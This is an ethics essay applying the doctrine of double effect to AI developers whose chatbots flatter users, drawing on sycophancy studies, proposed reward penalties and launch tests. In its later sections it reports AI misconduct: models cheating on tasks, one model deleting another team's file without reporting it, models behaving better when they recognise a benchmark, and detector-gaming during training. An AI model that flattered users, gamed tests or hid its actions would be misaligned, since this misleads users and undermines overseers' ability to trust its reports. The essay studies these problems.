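The retention developer tried to excuse itself by describing its means narrowly, as pleasing people. Foot noticed that almost anyone can do this. In her example, a party of explorers is leaving a cave when the fat man at the front gets stuck in the exit. Floodwater is rising behind them, and they have a stick of dynamite. If they used it to clear the exit, they might say, "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces." Foot thinks that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, because the man's death is too close to what the explorers aim at. She concedes that it is hard to say how close is too close, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

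Bennett shows how many harms this excuse could cover. A terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends. If they could come back to life afterwards, his plan would work just as well. An arsonist only needs the building to be ashes until the insurance company pays. Bennett says these results follow from the only account of intention he can make sense of, on which we should "shave it as close as possible" when we say what someone intends. The same problem arises with the swindler who needs people to believe a claim but does not need it to be false. If Bennett is right, hardly anyone intends harm, so double effect forbids very little.

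Bennett considers Gilbert Harman's suggestion that someone who has never distinguished two effects intends both together. This narrows the problem only a little, since a passing thought about the difference is enough to separate them. Oddly, it would also mean that a company that had never distinguished pleasing people from misleading them intended both, while a company with a written rule against sycophancy could say that it intended only to please.

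FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, gives two replies. The simpler one is to ask how the terror bomber plans to make the civilians seem dead. He plans to do it by killing them, so he has mistaken an earlier step in his plan for a side effect. A miracle might have let him succeed without killing anyone, but this shows only that he did not want the deaths for their own sake. Similarly, a developer that says it only wants to please people still has to explain how it plans to please those who are wrong.

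The bomber can still say that he intends only to hit people hard enough with his bombs that they seem dead. FitzPatrick's other reply addresses this by distinguishing causing a harm from constituting one. When a driver turns a runaway trolley onto a side track, the turning causes a death further along, but the turning and the death are separate events. When dynamite blows a man to pieces, his being blown to pieces is his being killed, rather than a cause of his death. FitzPatrick argues that an agent who knows that what they aim at constitutes a harm cannot aim at it without aiming at the harm.

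This gives a fairly clear answer about the retention developer. Suppose a user has made a mistake in a calculation, and the chatbot reassures them that it is correct. Their reassurance consists in believing something false, so the developer cannot aim at the reassurance and treat the false belief as a side effect. But if the user later loses money because of the mistake, the loss is a separate event that the false belief caused. In a similar case from FitzPatrick, someone cuts an attacker on Monday to get away, and the attacker dies of the wound on Tuesday. The person intended the cut but may only have foreseen the death. Likewise, the retention developer intends the deception but may only foresee the later harm it causes people.

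The helpfulness developer is harder to classify. On some questions raters prefer the false answer to any correction, so the model can win more approval only by giving the false answer more often. Raters seldom choose an answer because it is false, but on these questions the agreeable answer is the false one. Foot denies that describing one event in two ways makes it two events, so seeking approval on these questions looks inseparable from seeking falsehood.

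The developer can reply that it sought approval in general, to make the product useful, and never on these questions in particular, where approval did not make the product more useful. FitzPatrick's discussion of area bombing suggests that this reply may not be enough. An area bomber destroys a whole neighbourhood to kill one militant. The civilians who live there do nothing for his plan, and he would be happy if they were elsewhere. But destroying the neighbourhood includes destroying the people in it, just as erasing a computer file includes erasing its text. FitzPatrick therefore says the area bomber cannot call their deaths a side effect, whereas a bomber who tries to hit only a factory can. He still thinks terror bombing is usually worse, because the terror bomber seeks civilian deaths, while the area bomber acts in spite of them.

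If this is right, it matters how indiscriminate the training is. A developer that optimizes only for approval resembles the area bomber, while one that also rewards correct answers, or removes comparisons in which a false answer won, at least tries to hit the factory and miss the houses. The analogy is loose because training covers an enormous number of separate questions, and it is not obvious whether they make up one target or many. But it suggests that a developer's efforts against flattery are evidence of what it was aiming at, as well as being relevant to the precaution condition.

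FitzPatrick allows one exception that a developer might try to use, though not very convincingly. A lecturer gives a failing student an F, knowing that under university rules an F makes the student ineligible for financial aid. Having an F constitutes being ineligible, yet the lecturer may intend only the grade, because the university made the rule and the lecturer would change it if possible. A developer could similarly say that it asked for the best answers and the raters decided that false ones were best. But the developer chose the raters, wrote their instructions and decided what to do with their choices, so it is more like the university than the lecturer.

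FitzPatrick admits that his account leaves grey areas, but argues that we can still recognise clear cases, just as we can tell day from night despite dusk. However, Stuchlik (2021) says in *The Closeness Problem* that a criterion of closeness has proved extremely hard to specify, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest form of the objection remains unsolved.

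### Involving people in a plan

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, hoped to avoid the problem by asking whether an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and whether that involvement harms them. He calls such harmful involvement direct agency, and holds that it needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The terror bomber clearly means his bombs to hit the civilians, which is enough for direct agency, so we don't have to decide whether he also intends them to die.

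The retention developer also seems to be a direct agent, whether or not it needed people's beliefs to be false. It draws people into flattering conversations so that they will come back, and those conversations leave some of them with false beliefs.

Quinn objects to direct agency because of Kant's idea that we should not merely use people. The direct agent treats people "as if they were then and there for his purposes". If a plan can use someone only by sacrificing something their rights protect, such as their life or freedom, they should take part only voluntarily. People who ask a chatbot about their business plan have not thereby agreed to let a company mislead them to improve its retention figures.

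Critics reply that people harmed as a side effect usually have not consented either. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that if a lack of consent makes it wrong to harm the terror bomber's victims, it should count equally against harming the tactical bomber's victims.

Quinn's definition may also cover too much. The helpfulness developer, too, deliberately involves people for its own purpose, since it wants them to use its chatbot and rely on the answers, and some are harmed by relying on false ones. The same is true of almost any company that sells a useful product with a known defect. McMahan similarly argues that a court restricts jurors' freedom by deliberately involving them in its work, and that there is no special objection to this.

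Quinn excludes such cases by applying the principle only where the agent's act would violate someone's rights regardless of intent. This causes trouble when the harm is deception. As McMahan notes, people usually think of the right not to be lied to as a right against intentional deception only, and Quinn's version seems to leave no room for such a right. A critic of the retention developer would have to find a right that a company can violate without meaning to deceive anyone, such as a right to know about a defect the company knows about.

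Fischer and colleagues also argue that the problem of closeness returns. In one of their cases, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by inventing a story about music at the coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and will hit Sam, and they do. Jack deceived Sam and benefited from his absence, so this is direct agency, yet Sam's death looks like a side effect. Quinn could say that the harm has to come from exactly what served Jack's purpose, Sam's absence from the library. But then the terror bombing would again not count as harmful direct agency, because what served the bomber's purpose was exactly that the civilians seemed dead.

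The two kinds of developer raise the same difficulty. Even the helpfulness developer is a direct agent on the looser reading, and even the retention developer might not be one on the stricter reading, because its users came back for the pleasure and not because they were mistaken.

McMahan's own revision separates them better. He counts an act as direct agency if the agent intends an effect on a person that is bad for them, as the agent describes it or under another description the agent knows also fits. He also counts intended effects that the agent believes will cause the person significant harm, or a high probability of it. The retention developer intends people to be pleased by praise that it knows is often false, and it knows that "misled" describes them equally well. The helpfulness developer intends only that people use and rely on its answers. If relying on them is unlikely to do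 any particular user significant harm, this is indirect agency. That could change if the model misled people often enough, or about something important enough, to make serious harm likely.

Nelkin and Rickless (2014), in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, keep Quinn's distinction but limit it to cases where the agent foresees the harm, the good cannot come about unless someone is harmed, and no lesser harm would be enough. In those cases, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, other things being equal. The distinction therefore does not apply to a developer that could have made an equally useful product without the flattery, because the harm was unnecessary.

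Quinn offers what Nelkin and Rickless call a "dependent right" rationale, in which the objection to using people takes effect only when the act violates some other right. They also replace this with an "independent right" rationale, in which the objection does not depend on another right. This suits deception better, because users whom a company had misled for its own purposes could object to that treatment directly, without first showing that the company lied to them in the strict sense.

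### Acting because of an effect

Frances Kamm thinks there is a third possibility besides intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. In an example from *Intricate Ethics* (2007), someone wants to give a party so that their friends can have fun, but does not want to clean up alone afterwards. They realize that the guests will feel indebted and will help. They give the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, and would not have given it otherwise, but they do not give it *in order to* make anyone feel indebted. Kamm's revised principle, the Doctrine of Triple Effect, can sometimes permit people to act because a bad effect will occur, provided they do not aim at it.

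The two tests for intention give different results for the party. The plan would fail if the guests did not feel indebted, so the first test counts their indebtedness as intended. But the host does nothing to make them feel indebted, so their indebtedness does not guide the host's planning in the way Bratman describes. If Kamm is right, the first test wrongly counts some effects as intended.

A developer could find itself in the host's position. Suppose it wants to offer a useful chatbot but cannot afford to run one. It then realizes that the chatbot will unavoidably flatter users for now, and that flattered users will keep paying for subscriptions. This income removes its reason not to launch. It therefore launches because users will enjoy the flattery, but not in order to flatter them.

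The retention developer cannot easily describe itself this way. It already had an honest version that it could have released, and it preferred the other one because of the extra visits. Even the developer that could not afford to launch could no longer use Kamm's defence if it later refused a way to remove the flattery for fear of losing subscribers. It would then be working to keep the flattery, like a host who reminds the guests how much they owe.

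### Whether the classification already contains the verdict

Joshua Knobe's experiments cast doubt on an assumption behind all these tests, that we can decide what a developer intended before deciding whether it did wrong. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care about the environment and starts the programme. 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said that he helped intentionally. In a second experiment, a lieutenant's order moved soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it, and the lieutenant did not care which. 77% said the harmful effect was intentional, and 30% said the helpful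 one was.

The chairman's attitude was the same in both versions, so people's disapproval of the harm seems to have affected whether they called it intentional. If that happens with chatbots, people who say that a company flattered its users intentionally may only be expressing disapproval. It would then be circular for them to justify their disapproval by saying that the flattery was intentional.

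The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this could affect the cases that philosophers use to defend double effect. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto one worker to save five others. Many people would say that the bystander foresaw the worker's death but did not intend it. If the bystander had diverted the trolley to save a rare wildflower, some of the same people might say that the bystander intended the death, although the death does not help achieve the goal in either case.

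Defenders can reply that Knobe's question was about a different idea. *Contrastive Intentions* cites his further finding that, in similar cases, most people who would say that an agent caused a side effect intentionally do not say that the agent had an intention to cause it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a related distinction between acting intentionally and acting with an intention, which *The Principle of Double Effect* (Murphy, 2013) applies to the principle. Someone who practises the trumpet at midnight, knowing that it will wake the neighbours, arguably wakes them intentionally but does not play with the intention of waking anyone. To decide whether a harm is a means, we need to know what the agent was trying to achieve and how, and Knobe did not originally ask people about that.

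We can also check for this bias by replacing the bad effect with a good one and keeping the plan the same. Suppose the retention developer had found that people came back more often to a version that corrected their mistakes, and released it for that reason. Most people would readily say that correcting users was its means of keeping them. Now suppose the helpfulness developer's training also happened to improve its users' spelling. Few people would say that the developer was aiming at better spelling, even if it had expected the improvement. These classifications match the tests' results for flattery, although here there is nothing to disapprove of.

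## Whether the benefits justify the harm and enough was done to reduce it

Even a developer whose chatbot flatters people only as a side effect has to show that the intended benefits justify the harm and that it made a real effort to reduce that harm.

### What users gain

Preference training helps turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and explains things clearly. It can also make answers more accurate, as Chandna and colleagues found when they reran the reading experiment with the full passages.

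The size of the benefit is harder to establish because developers often measure it by how highly people rate the answers. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality than answers that disapproved of what the user had done. A developer that relies on such ratings will count some of the harm as a benefit. Developers can avoid this mistake with code by checking whether the program runs, but they have no such test for most advice.

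A chatbot's usefulness justifies only the flattery that the developer could not remove without losing some of that usefulness. Similarly, a hospital cannot justify careless hygiene by pointing to the lives its surgeons save, because they could have saved the same patients with clean hands. Whether the harm is proportionate therefore depends partly on what remedies exist and what the developer would have to give up to use them.

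### How flattery affects people

Cheng and colleagues released a preprint with two experiments in 2025, and the version that *Science* published in March 2026 added a third. They began by comparing eleven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, with people. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This average covers three kinds of message:

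- In 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points, or about 87%.
- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, other members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.
- In 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pretending to have posted some documents or copying a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

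The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the person had not been wrong, called their intention to clean up "commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that the community had condemned. The rates also cover only replies that clearly took a side, which for the typical model was 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. A model that usually stayed neutral could therefore still have a high rate.

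The three preregistered experiments tested how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which most people thought they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either supported or criticized them. The table compares those who received support with those who received criticism.

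| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where willingness to repair changed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Even so, people trusted the supportive replies more and were 13% more willing to return to whoever gave them.

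None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. The researchers also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, not whether they later made up with anyone. All the participants lived in the United States.

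Much of this flattery is bad judgement rather than false statements of fact, so the experiments do not directly measure the harm of dishonest answers. But participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Even if the chatbot got no facts wrong, these participants falsely believed they had received an independent opinion when it had only repeated their own.

### Scale, vulnerable users and consent

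The more probable a harm is, the stronger the reason a developer needs to risk it, and harm is far more probable across all users than for any one of them. Suppose that flattery has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming a given user in a given week. With the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had in April 2025, the developer should expect about 500 serious harms every week. The developer is choosing how to train a model for everyone, so it has to justify the total harm.

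Nobody knows how often flattering chatbots harm their users. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* collects reports of delusional thinking, self-harm and substance abuse among users, but says that significant gaps remain in our understanding of the causes and effects. Some of these people might have come to harm anyway. Cheng and colleagues found milder effects across people of different ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, so the danger is not confined to people who were already unwell.

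Flattery is also most common in some of the conversations where people are least able to check the answer. In a study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a Pew survey which found that 12% of American teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support or guidance.

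The people who benefit most are often not the ones harmed most. A model that helps a programmer write working code may also encourage someone losing touch with reality to stop taking their medication. If a developer only adds up benefits and harms, a small convenience for enough programmers could outweigh almost anything that happens to a few vulnerable people. Most people would not accept this if the developer could protect those few with reasonable effort.

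Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the chatbot, such as the friend who does not get an apology. They gain nothing from the product and have no say in how its developer trains it.

Liking a flattering answer is different from agreeing to be misled, especially when people mistake the flattery for an objective opinion. This weakens a developer's possible defence that users consent because they choose the chatbot and like the way it talks to them. In the second experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its effect on their judgement, so such a label does not protect them. Cheng and colleagues suggest warning people about sycophancy itself, but they did not test this. Someone who reads a clear explanation and then switches on an "encouraging" mode has consented to much more than someone who only opened the app.

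We have no common unit for comparing a repaired computer program with a friendship that ended because nobody apologized. We also do not know what people would have done without a chatbot. Some would have asked a friend, who might have flattered them too. I think preference training as a whole probably does more good than harm, but that would not excuse a developer that could have avoided much of the harm while keeping most of the good.

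### Accepting a cost

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer added the requirement to make some sacrifice because he thought the traditional conditions were too easy for soldiers to meet. A soldier gives up nothing by not wanting civilians to die. In one of his examples, a soldier in the First World War had to throw grenades into cellars where German troops might be hiding. He shouted a warning first in case there were civilians inside, although this gave any Germans a chance to shoot. Walzer allows soldiers to stop taking on more risk at roughly the point where further caution would doom the mission or lead to losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

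A developer risks only money, time and market share. It therefore seems fair to ask at least as much of it as of people who must risk their lives to reduce harm, as long as this doesn't make its chatbot useless.

The developer may object that its users will move to a more flattering competitor, leaving them no better off. This worry is realistic, given the finding that people are more willing to return to a flattering chatbot. It is a good reason to want rules that bind every developer, but a weaker reason for doing nothing. A soldier, likewise, could not justify skipping the warning by saying that the next unit would not give one.

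### Remedies and what they cost

To reduce the effect of flattery on people's judgement, the developer has to change what the chatbot tells them. Making the chatbot sound less friendly would be easier, but it probably does not work. Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral tone did not reduce the effect.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

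corrected reward = r − λA

As before, r is the reward model's score, and A is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 otherwise. They set the penalty, λ, at the smallest value that stops training from making endorsement more common:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of the weight e^(βr) over the endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over the correcting ones. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, where endorsing answers scored 0.5 and correcting answers scored 0, the penalty is 0.5. This cancels the gap, so agreement stays at 40% however hard the developer trains the model. In the example where a few endorsing answers had very high scores, training at β = 0.5 needs no penalty, but training at β = 1 needs a penalty of about 1.1. A developer that trains harder must therefore recalculate the penalty.

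This penalty only prevents training from increasing sycophancy. A base model that endorses a false belief in 40% of its answers will still do so after training, unless the developer chooses a larger penalty. In theory, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase also preserves as much as possible of what the model gained from training. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing between answers.

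Detecting agreement reliably is the harder problem. A developer can check for it with another language model or look for signs of it in the internal activity of the model being trained. But users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support that belief by leaving out relevant facts. Training against an unreliable detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by agreeing in ways the detector classifies as neutral. The developer also needs to know when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

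Developers could also use raters who did not write the prompt. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour answers matching their own misconceptions, independent raters should reward fewer of these answers. But developers would have to pay them, whereas users' clicks are free, and would lose information that only users have, such as whether the advice worked. Independent raters might still choose the kinder answer while knowing that it is false.

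Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with written principles or supervision by another model. Principles are easier to inspect than thousands of human ratings, but they can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this in criteria that favoured social harmony over correcting users. A developer therefore has to test what its principles reward.

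A developer also has to check whether the training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas that looked quite different from the training. Training on cases similar to the test also improved the test scores, but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". These findings are not specifically about sycophancy, but they suggest that a developer could train a model to pass a sycophancy test without making it much less sycophantic elsewhere.

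A developer can also run a sycophancy test before each launch and refuse to release a model that fails. OpenAI had no such test in April 2025. Running the test takes fairly few resources, but acting on the result can mean delaying a product or giving up an improvement that users wanted, which is the kind of sacrifice Walzer had in mind. If nobody can use the test to stop a launch, the developer sacrifices less, but users get less protection.

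### How sycophantic models are now

Developers often report progress by comparing their new models with their old ones. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* reports that Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions. The system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but also reports slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This side effect of the remedy also harms users, because a discouraging answer can guide them as poorly as a flattering one.

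Independent tests suggest that the problem remains. BusinessGreen's *Sycophantic by design* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users objected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a score of 17.0% on its sycophancy benchmark. Tests differ in what they count as sycophancy, so comparing these results is not a sound way to rank models.

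Good results may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting designed to elicit cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as a benchmark. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it concerned cheating rather than flattery. Still, a developer that relies on a launch test should check whether its model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested.

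### Whether the harm is avoidable

Gray Swan found very large differences in how often models cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, each of which Gray Swan runs five times. In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

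Comparing models from the same company is a more convincing way to judge whether it could have prevented cheating than comparing its model with a rival's that hardly ever cheats. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so Google evidently can build a model that cheats much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the two may differ in size and cost as well as training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute attributed cheating substantially to the specific training techniques that developers use, "and not just raw capability". Developers can reduce cheating a great deal, but nobody has shown that they can eliminate it. Every model the institute tested cheated at least sometimes, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% to 14.1%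 for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each.

A developer that has solved cheating on tasks may not have solved sycophancy. Customers don't want a model that deletes other people's files, so preventing this makes the product more appealing to them. But many customers like flattery, at least in the short term, so a company that reduces it may lose some of them. A low rate of cheating is therefore little evidence of whether a company has been willing to risk losing customers to reduce sycophancy.

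Differences between models are more direct evidence that sycophancy is avoidable. Some of the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested almost never agreed inappropriately, while others often did. The Decoder reports similarly large differences on Spiral-Bench, a 2025 test that simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user and scores how safely the model responds. GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. But even the least sycophantic model that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. Developers can apparently prevent most agreement with plain factual mistakes, but they have had less success preventing flattery about users' behavior.

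This makes it hard for a developer to defend a high rate of factual sycophancy as an unavoidable side effect of making a chatbot useful. A developer that has tried several remedies and still has some flattery left can defend itself much better than one that never measured it. The claim that sycophancy is unavoidable was already weak in April 2025, when OpenAI launched the HH update despite its testers' unease. OpenAI did take some precautions, and it withdrew the update quickly, but delaying the launch to find out what was bothering the testers would have been a modest sacrifice.

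OpenAI's decision to go back to GG is easier to defend, because both users and OpenAI benefited from that version's other improvements. Keeping GG briefly while working on a fix could satisfy Walzer's requirement, though the justification would weaken the longer the fix took. OpenAI could easily have included a clear warning in its explanation that GG was also too flattering.

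## Objections to giving intention any weight in what may be done

Whether users' false beliefs are a means or a side effect matters only if the answer can change what a developer may do. Until about 1970, most moral philosophers thought it could. In *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, McMahan (2009) reports that this consensus no longer holds and that the doctrine of double effect is probably now a minority position. As an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he read submissions by younger philosophers who dismissed the doctrine in a footnote. McMahan still defends the idea behind it.

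### Two identical training runs

Suppose the aiming developer and the foreseeing developer train with the same data, the same reward model and even the same random numbers, so they get identical models that give identical answers. Each releases its model to a million people, and the same number of users end up with false beliefs in each case. The aiming developer wanted to flatter people into coming back, while the foreseeing developer wanted to make something useful and expected the flattery. Suppose also that both had the same alternatives and that neither will change its model after the release.

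Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can argue as follows:

1. Whether an agent may do something depends only on its expected results, meaning its good and bad results weighted by their probability, compared with those of the alternatives.
2. The two runs have the same expected results, and so do the alternatives open to each developer.
3. Therefore, either both developers may start the run or neither may.

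The argument is valid and we have stipulated its second premise, so the dispute is about the first. Defenders of double effect reject that premise, and a consequentialist who merely asserts it gives them no reason to change their minds.

James Rachels argued that intention does not affect whether an act is right, using an example in which nobody is harmed. Jack visits his lonely grandmother to cheer her up. Jill also visits her and cheers her up just as much, but does so because she hopes to be included in the will. Rachels thought that both did the right thing and that their different intentions bear only on their character.

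Defenders of double effect can agree about Jill, because wanting an inheritance is unattractive but not wrong. McMahan makes this reply to a similar example of Scanlon's. The principle does not require people to act for the best reasons. Someone who refrains from stealing only to stay out of prison acts permissibly, because that aim is acceptable. To test the principle, we need a case in which one agent aims at a harm and the other does not, as in the two training runs.

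Bennett finds no morally important difference between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber when the deaths are equally numerous and equally probable. Both would be glad to hear that many civilians had died, the tactical bomber because a report of few deaths would mean that his bombs had missed the factory. Each would also prefer to achieve his goal without killing anyone. Similarly, if the foreseeing developer believes that successful training always produces some flattery, it may be relieved to find some in an early test.

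Bennett also points out that intending one thing is normally worse than intending another because the first thing is worse. In the cases the principle is meant to distinguish, the results are equally bad, so the intention has to account for the whole moral difference. He calls this odd but not absurd, so he does not treat it as a refutation.

According to Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Uwe Steinhoff thinks the usual pairs of cases still persuade people because the cases differ in more than the agent's intention. When he holds everything else constant, he sees no difference in what the agents may do. The two training runs differ only in the developer's intention, although it takes some effort to keep other differences out. Anyone who pictures the developer that aims at dishonesty hiding its test results or resisting a fix has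 also made its conduct worse.

McMahan points out that many consequentialists would accept that a bad intention is a bad result in itself. This would make the second premise false, but it would seldom change the verdict. McMahan gives intention more weight than consequentialists do, yet he would still rather prevent 101 people from stumbling off a cliff than prevent a murderer from pushing 100 others. If the malice of 100 murders matters less than one extra death, the aiming developer's attitude could change the verdict only when the benefits and harms of the run were almost equal.

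### Looking at the situation

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target beside a children's hospital. He is told that he may if he would be aiming at the target, but not if he would be aiming at the children. "What a queer performance this would be!" she writes, in a passage that McMahan quotes. She thinks the pilot should look at the facts about the target and the hospital rather than at his own intentions. Her objection does not depend on consequentialism. She accepts, for instance, that killing someone is often worse than letting them die, even when the results are the same.

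An engineer who asked whether she could start a training run would find such advice equally strange. She would expect to discuss how the raters had chosen, who would use the model, what earlier tests had found and whether a better reward was available. She might not know why management wanted the run.

McMahan replies that defenders of double effect do not ask anyone to inspect their own intentions. People who want to act permissibly usually settle what they may do before they form an intention, so they would have no intention to inspect. On his account, the principle is about which facts can count as reasons. The pilot can look at the children and see that frightening the enemy is no reason to kill them. Similarly, someone in a planning meeting could see that users' willingness to believe false praise is no reason to go ahead with the training run. That person would be thinking about the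 users rather than the purity of their own motives.

This answers the charge of self-absorption, but not the example of the identical runs. Suppose the model's usefulness is enough to justify the run. If we set aside the aiming developer's bad reason, a sufficient reason remains, even though the developer did not act on it. McMahan has shown that the aiming developer reasons badly, but it is less clear that he has shown that the developer is not permitted to start the run.

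Bennett distinguishes first-order morality, which guides people deciding what to do, from second-order morality, which is used to judge people for what they have done. He would say that intentions matter only to the second. Scanlon, in *Intention and Permissibility*, draws a similar line between guiding an action and appraising the agent. On this view, a developer that aims at dishonesty may deserve more criticism than one that only foresees it, but its aims do not affect which training runs it may start.

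In Thomson's other well-known case, Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is obviously permissible for him to give it to her. McMahan answers that an act can be permissible given the facts but not given what the agent believes or what the evidence supports. A loving husband who reasonably believed the cure was poison would raise the same puzzle, so the puzzle has little to do with bad intentions.

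A developer could be in Alfred's position if it tried to train a model to flatter users but mislabelled its data, so that the reward favoured correcting them. Releasing the resulting honest model would be permissible relative to the facts but not relative to the developer's beliefs. The developer that foresaw flattery cannot use this ambiguity as a defence, because its model flatters users as it expected.

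### What the victims can object to

Kamm puts the objection from the victims' point of view. She argues that if a tactical bomber could permissibly have caused the same deaths, nothing about the effects on the terror bomber's victims makes his act wrong, and they have no right to have him act only for a good reason. The users of the two identical models are in the same position, because they all receive the same answers.

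McMahan thinks this argument proves too much. In his example, an enemy is about to murder an innocent man, and you could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. That injury is serious enough that you may let him die. You then realise that his organs could save several other people, but that the enemy might damage them. So you shoot the innocent man first, accepting the broken bones. He would have died at the same moment anyway, so he can point to no bad effect on him, but most people think you have violated his right not to be killed.

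If they are right, people can have rights that do not depend on whether an act leaves them worse off. McMahan suggests that these could include the right Quinn proposed, a stronger right against harm that someone intends as a means. This is a problem for Thomson and Kamm, who distinguish killing from letting die, but not for consequentialists who reject both that distinction and the one between intended and foreseen harm. In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Woollard similarly argues that anyone who rejects consequentialism should accept double effect or some replacement for it.

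Even if a developer that aims to mislead its users wrongs them in a special way, this may not matter much to anyone deciding whether to stop it. McMahan imagines a commander who has good reason to destroy a military target beside a hospital. One pilot has the right intention but would probably miss. The other would hit the target precisely, but only because he wants to destroy the hospital and terrorise the enemy. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act impermissibly and that the commander may send him anyway. By the same reasoning, a regulator choosing which of two models to allow should care mainly about how often each misleads people. The developers' motives would matter chiefly as evidence of what they will do next.

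### Removing the agent's state of mind

Some defenders of double effect respond to Thomson by changing the principle. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that her objection misunderstands the role of intention, and restates the principle using the distinction between types of act and particular instances of them. Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, drops the agent's intentions altogether and instead gives less weight to benefits that come at other people's expense.

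Nye's proposal could be useful for judging a chatbot. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the flattering version kept eight more users in every hundred than the honest one, all people whose mistakes it had endorsed. On Nye's view, a developer should discount the benefit of keeping those eight users, even if it never planned to keep them by flattery. It need not discount the benefit of working code, which doesn't depend on misleading anyone. But the same discount would apply to both of the identical runs, so the developer that only foresaw the dishonesty would gain nothing from its better motives.

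On a related view, an act is permissible if someone could have done it with a good intention. Both runs would pass this test, since anybody could start the same run to make a useful product, so the test would not distinguish the developer who foresees dishonesty from the one who aims at it. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, argues that appealing to possible intentions does not rescue the doctrine.

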